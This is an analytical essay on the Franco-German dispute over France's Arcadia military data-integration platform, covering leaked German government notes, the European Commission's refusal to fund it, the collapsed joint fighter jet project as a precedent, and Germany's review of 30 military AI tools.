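Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) accepted that depending so much on American infrastructure was risky, but argued that a NATO-wide approach to sharing data was the only viable option for the time being. It appeared a year before France took Arcadia to an alliance exercise, so its view of the options may be a little dated. NATO's purchase of a new air-command system is a useful example of how to depend less on one company. NATO held a competition and gave contracts to Palantir, the American company Anduril and the French joint venture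 Athea. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*, each will install its product in NATO's own environment for evaluation, and the platform will use open standards. NATO should then be able to compare the products, which it could not do when it bought Maven.

### What the German notes say about Arcadia

Germany's objection to Arcadia became public on 3 September 2026, when Politico's Chris Lunday and Laura Kayali reported on internal government notes. What follows is based on TNW's account, but TNW had not seen the notes. Politico got no comment from either country's ministry.

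According to the notes, Arcadia's data and technology come exclusively from French defence companies, including Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, and working with Arcadia must not undermine Germany's efforts to build its own sovereign data-integration platform. Germany will still have to share information with Arcadia, so any platform it builds must be able to work alongside it.

These points are compatible, because a country can refuse to buy a neighbour's system and still connect to it, as NATO members have done with each other's radios and command systems for decades. But the third point limits the first. If a German platform must exchange data with Arcadia, Germany cannot ignore French decisions about formats and definitions.

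The notes are working documents, and TNW does not report who wrote them or whether a minister approved them. They are good evidence of what some German officials thought in late summer, but they are not a government decision.

Depending on a French supplier is different from depending on an American one. French companies are subject to EU law, which Germany helps make, and France isn't far enough ahead in AI to gain much leverage by withholding its technology. But a European ally can still block exports. When Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, it held up deliveries of jointly made weapons that Britain and France wanted to sell. French officials have as much reason to be wary of German components as German officials have to be wary of French ones.

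### How French the suppliers are

The claim that Arcadia's technology is exclusively French is least convincing in the case of Airbus. The French and German states each own about 11 per cent of the company and Spain owns about 4 per cent. Its defence division is based near Munich. In the dispute over the joint fighter jet, Airbus represented German interests against the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation, so it is odd for German officials to count Airbus as French a few months later.

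Airbus has large sites in France and Germany, and it isn't publicly known which of them work on Arcadia. If the engineers and the code are in France and the customer is the French procurement agency, Airbus's German shareholders will not help the Bundeswehr much when it wants the software changed.

The description fits the other three companies better. Safran.AI belongs to a French aerospace group. Mistral is French but has foreign investors. Thales hopes to supply every layer of Arcadia, and the French state and Dassault Aviation each own about a quarter of it. German officials who remember the fighter jet project would notice Dassault's stake.

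Arcadia is software for headquarters, and using it would not require anyone to fly a French aircraft. TNW nevertheless goes further than the notes and argues that a German general using Arcadia would depend on "French airframes".

France has since promised that Arcadia will have several suppliers. This only partly answers the objection, since the notes already named four. A supplier from another country with an important part of the work would answer it. Systematic, the Danish bidder, could still fill that role, so the claim may soon be out of date. A German company with the right to read and change the code would reassure Berlin more, but France has not publicly offered this.

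### The European Commission's refusal

France also wanted the European Commission to recognise Arcadia as a European Defence Project of Common Interest. The Commission had initially earmarked €3.3 million in EU grants for it, according to the German notes, but concluded that Arcadia did not meet the criteria. France tried to keep the money and failed. The decision was, according to the notes, "as expected, criticized in particular by France".

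The EU intends this category for defence capabilities that several member states develop together and that serve the whole Union. TNW does not report which criteria Arcadia failed. La Lettre's explanation that the project was too French fits that purpose. If La Lettre is right, the Commission judged the project on who took part rather than on how well the software worked.

If so, the reasoning in the German notes is slightly circular. German officials are wary of Arcadia because it is French, but the Commission would have been more likely to accept it as European if Germany had joined. Brussels is still open to a new application once the project is more mature, and France could probably improve its chances by bringing in other countries first.

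The €3.3 million hardly matters, since it is about a thousandth of Arcadia's cost if the system costs €3 billion. Recognition would have mattered more, because it would have let France present Arcadia to other governments as a European system. TNW treats the refusal as a sign that Arcadia could not meet Europe's own standard. That is partly fair, but a project at the prototype stage with one participating country was always going to find that standard hard to meet.

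### The joint fighter jet as a precedent

People who doubt that France and Germany can share this software usually point to their joint fighter jet project, which collapsed in June 2026. President Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System in 2017, together with a joint tank. France was to lead on the aircraft and Germany on the tank. Noll (2026), in *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*, describes a long dispute over the project's intellectual property and leadership that became a fight over who would dominate the technology in future.

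Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, blamed industry, saying that both governments would have liked to continue but "our hands were tied". This somewhat understates the responsibility of the governments, which had chosen the companies, written the rules and were going to pay for the aircraft. Cédric Perrin, who chairs the defence committee of the French Senate, described a deeper change: "We have moved from diverging ambitions to competing ambitions."

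The tank project is also in trouble, for reasons closer to those in the software case. Germany wants protection and firepower for NATO's eastern flank, while France wants a tank light enough to fly abroad. Rheinmetall, which joined the project with strong German backing, has been marketing its own tank. Rheinmetall and Helsing are also each developing their own battlefield software, and both would lose work if the German government adopted Arcadia.

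Two countries can cooperate on software more easily than on an aircraft, though. To share a fighter, they have to agree on one airframe, one engine and one production line, and a company that loses a dispute over the wing has to live with the decision for forty years. With a shared data format, each country keeps its own software, and the two can revise the format if it works badly. They can also avoid disputes over intellectual property more easily, because they can exchange messages in a published format without handing over source code.

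Expectations are lower, which helps. *Macron and Merz move on from fighter jet heartbreak* (Chassany, 2026) quotes Paul Maurice of the French Institute of International Relations, who expects the fighter jet failure to push the two countries towards smaller, more clearly defined cooperation. A common data format would suit that approach better than the loosely worded undertaking of July 2026.

### After the September talks

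According to a separate German note, Chancellor Merz and Pistorius were due to discuss Arcadia in the second week of September. No outcome appears to be public, so it isn't known whether Merz backed the officials' caution, overruled it or put off the decision.

Germany's actions around that time are easier to follow. Daum's review of 30 AI tools became public on 10 September. *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*, a Reuters report published in Prothom Alo, does not mention Arcadia. Daum must have been planning the review before the talks, so it can't be a result of them. But the review and the shortlist that followed in November are both consistent with the notes.

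The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* interprets the review as a choice to build up a range of domestic options instead of backing one European champion. That seems right, but Germany will have to make products from several companies work together, while Palantir sells its functions in one system. If the products don't work together by 2028, the article argues, it will again be easy to make the case for buying Palantir's system.

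This points towards a national platform that exchanges data with its neighbours, one of three outcomes that TNW considered possible in September. The other two were Arcadia as one component of a wider European system and a French contribution running alongside German technology. Either could still happen if France chose a German supplier or Germany chose ChapsVision.

Political conditions may also change before either system is ready. France elects a new president in spring 2027, and Chassany reports that the July meeting took place amid concern about a possible victory for Marine Le Pen. If she won, Germany would have to decide how far to rely on French software under a president whose defence policy it cannot yet know.
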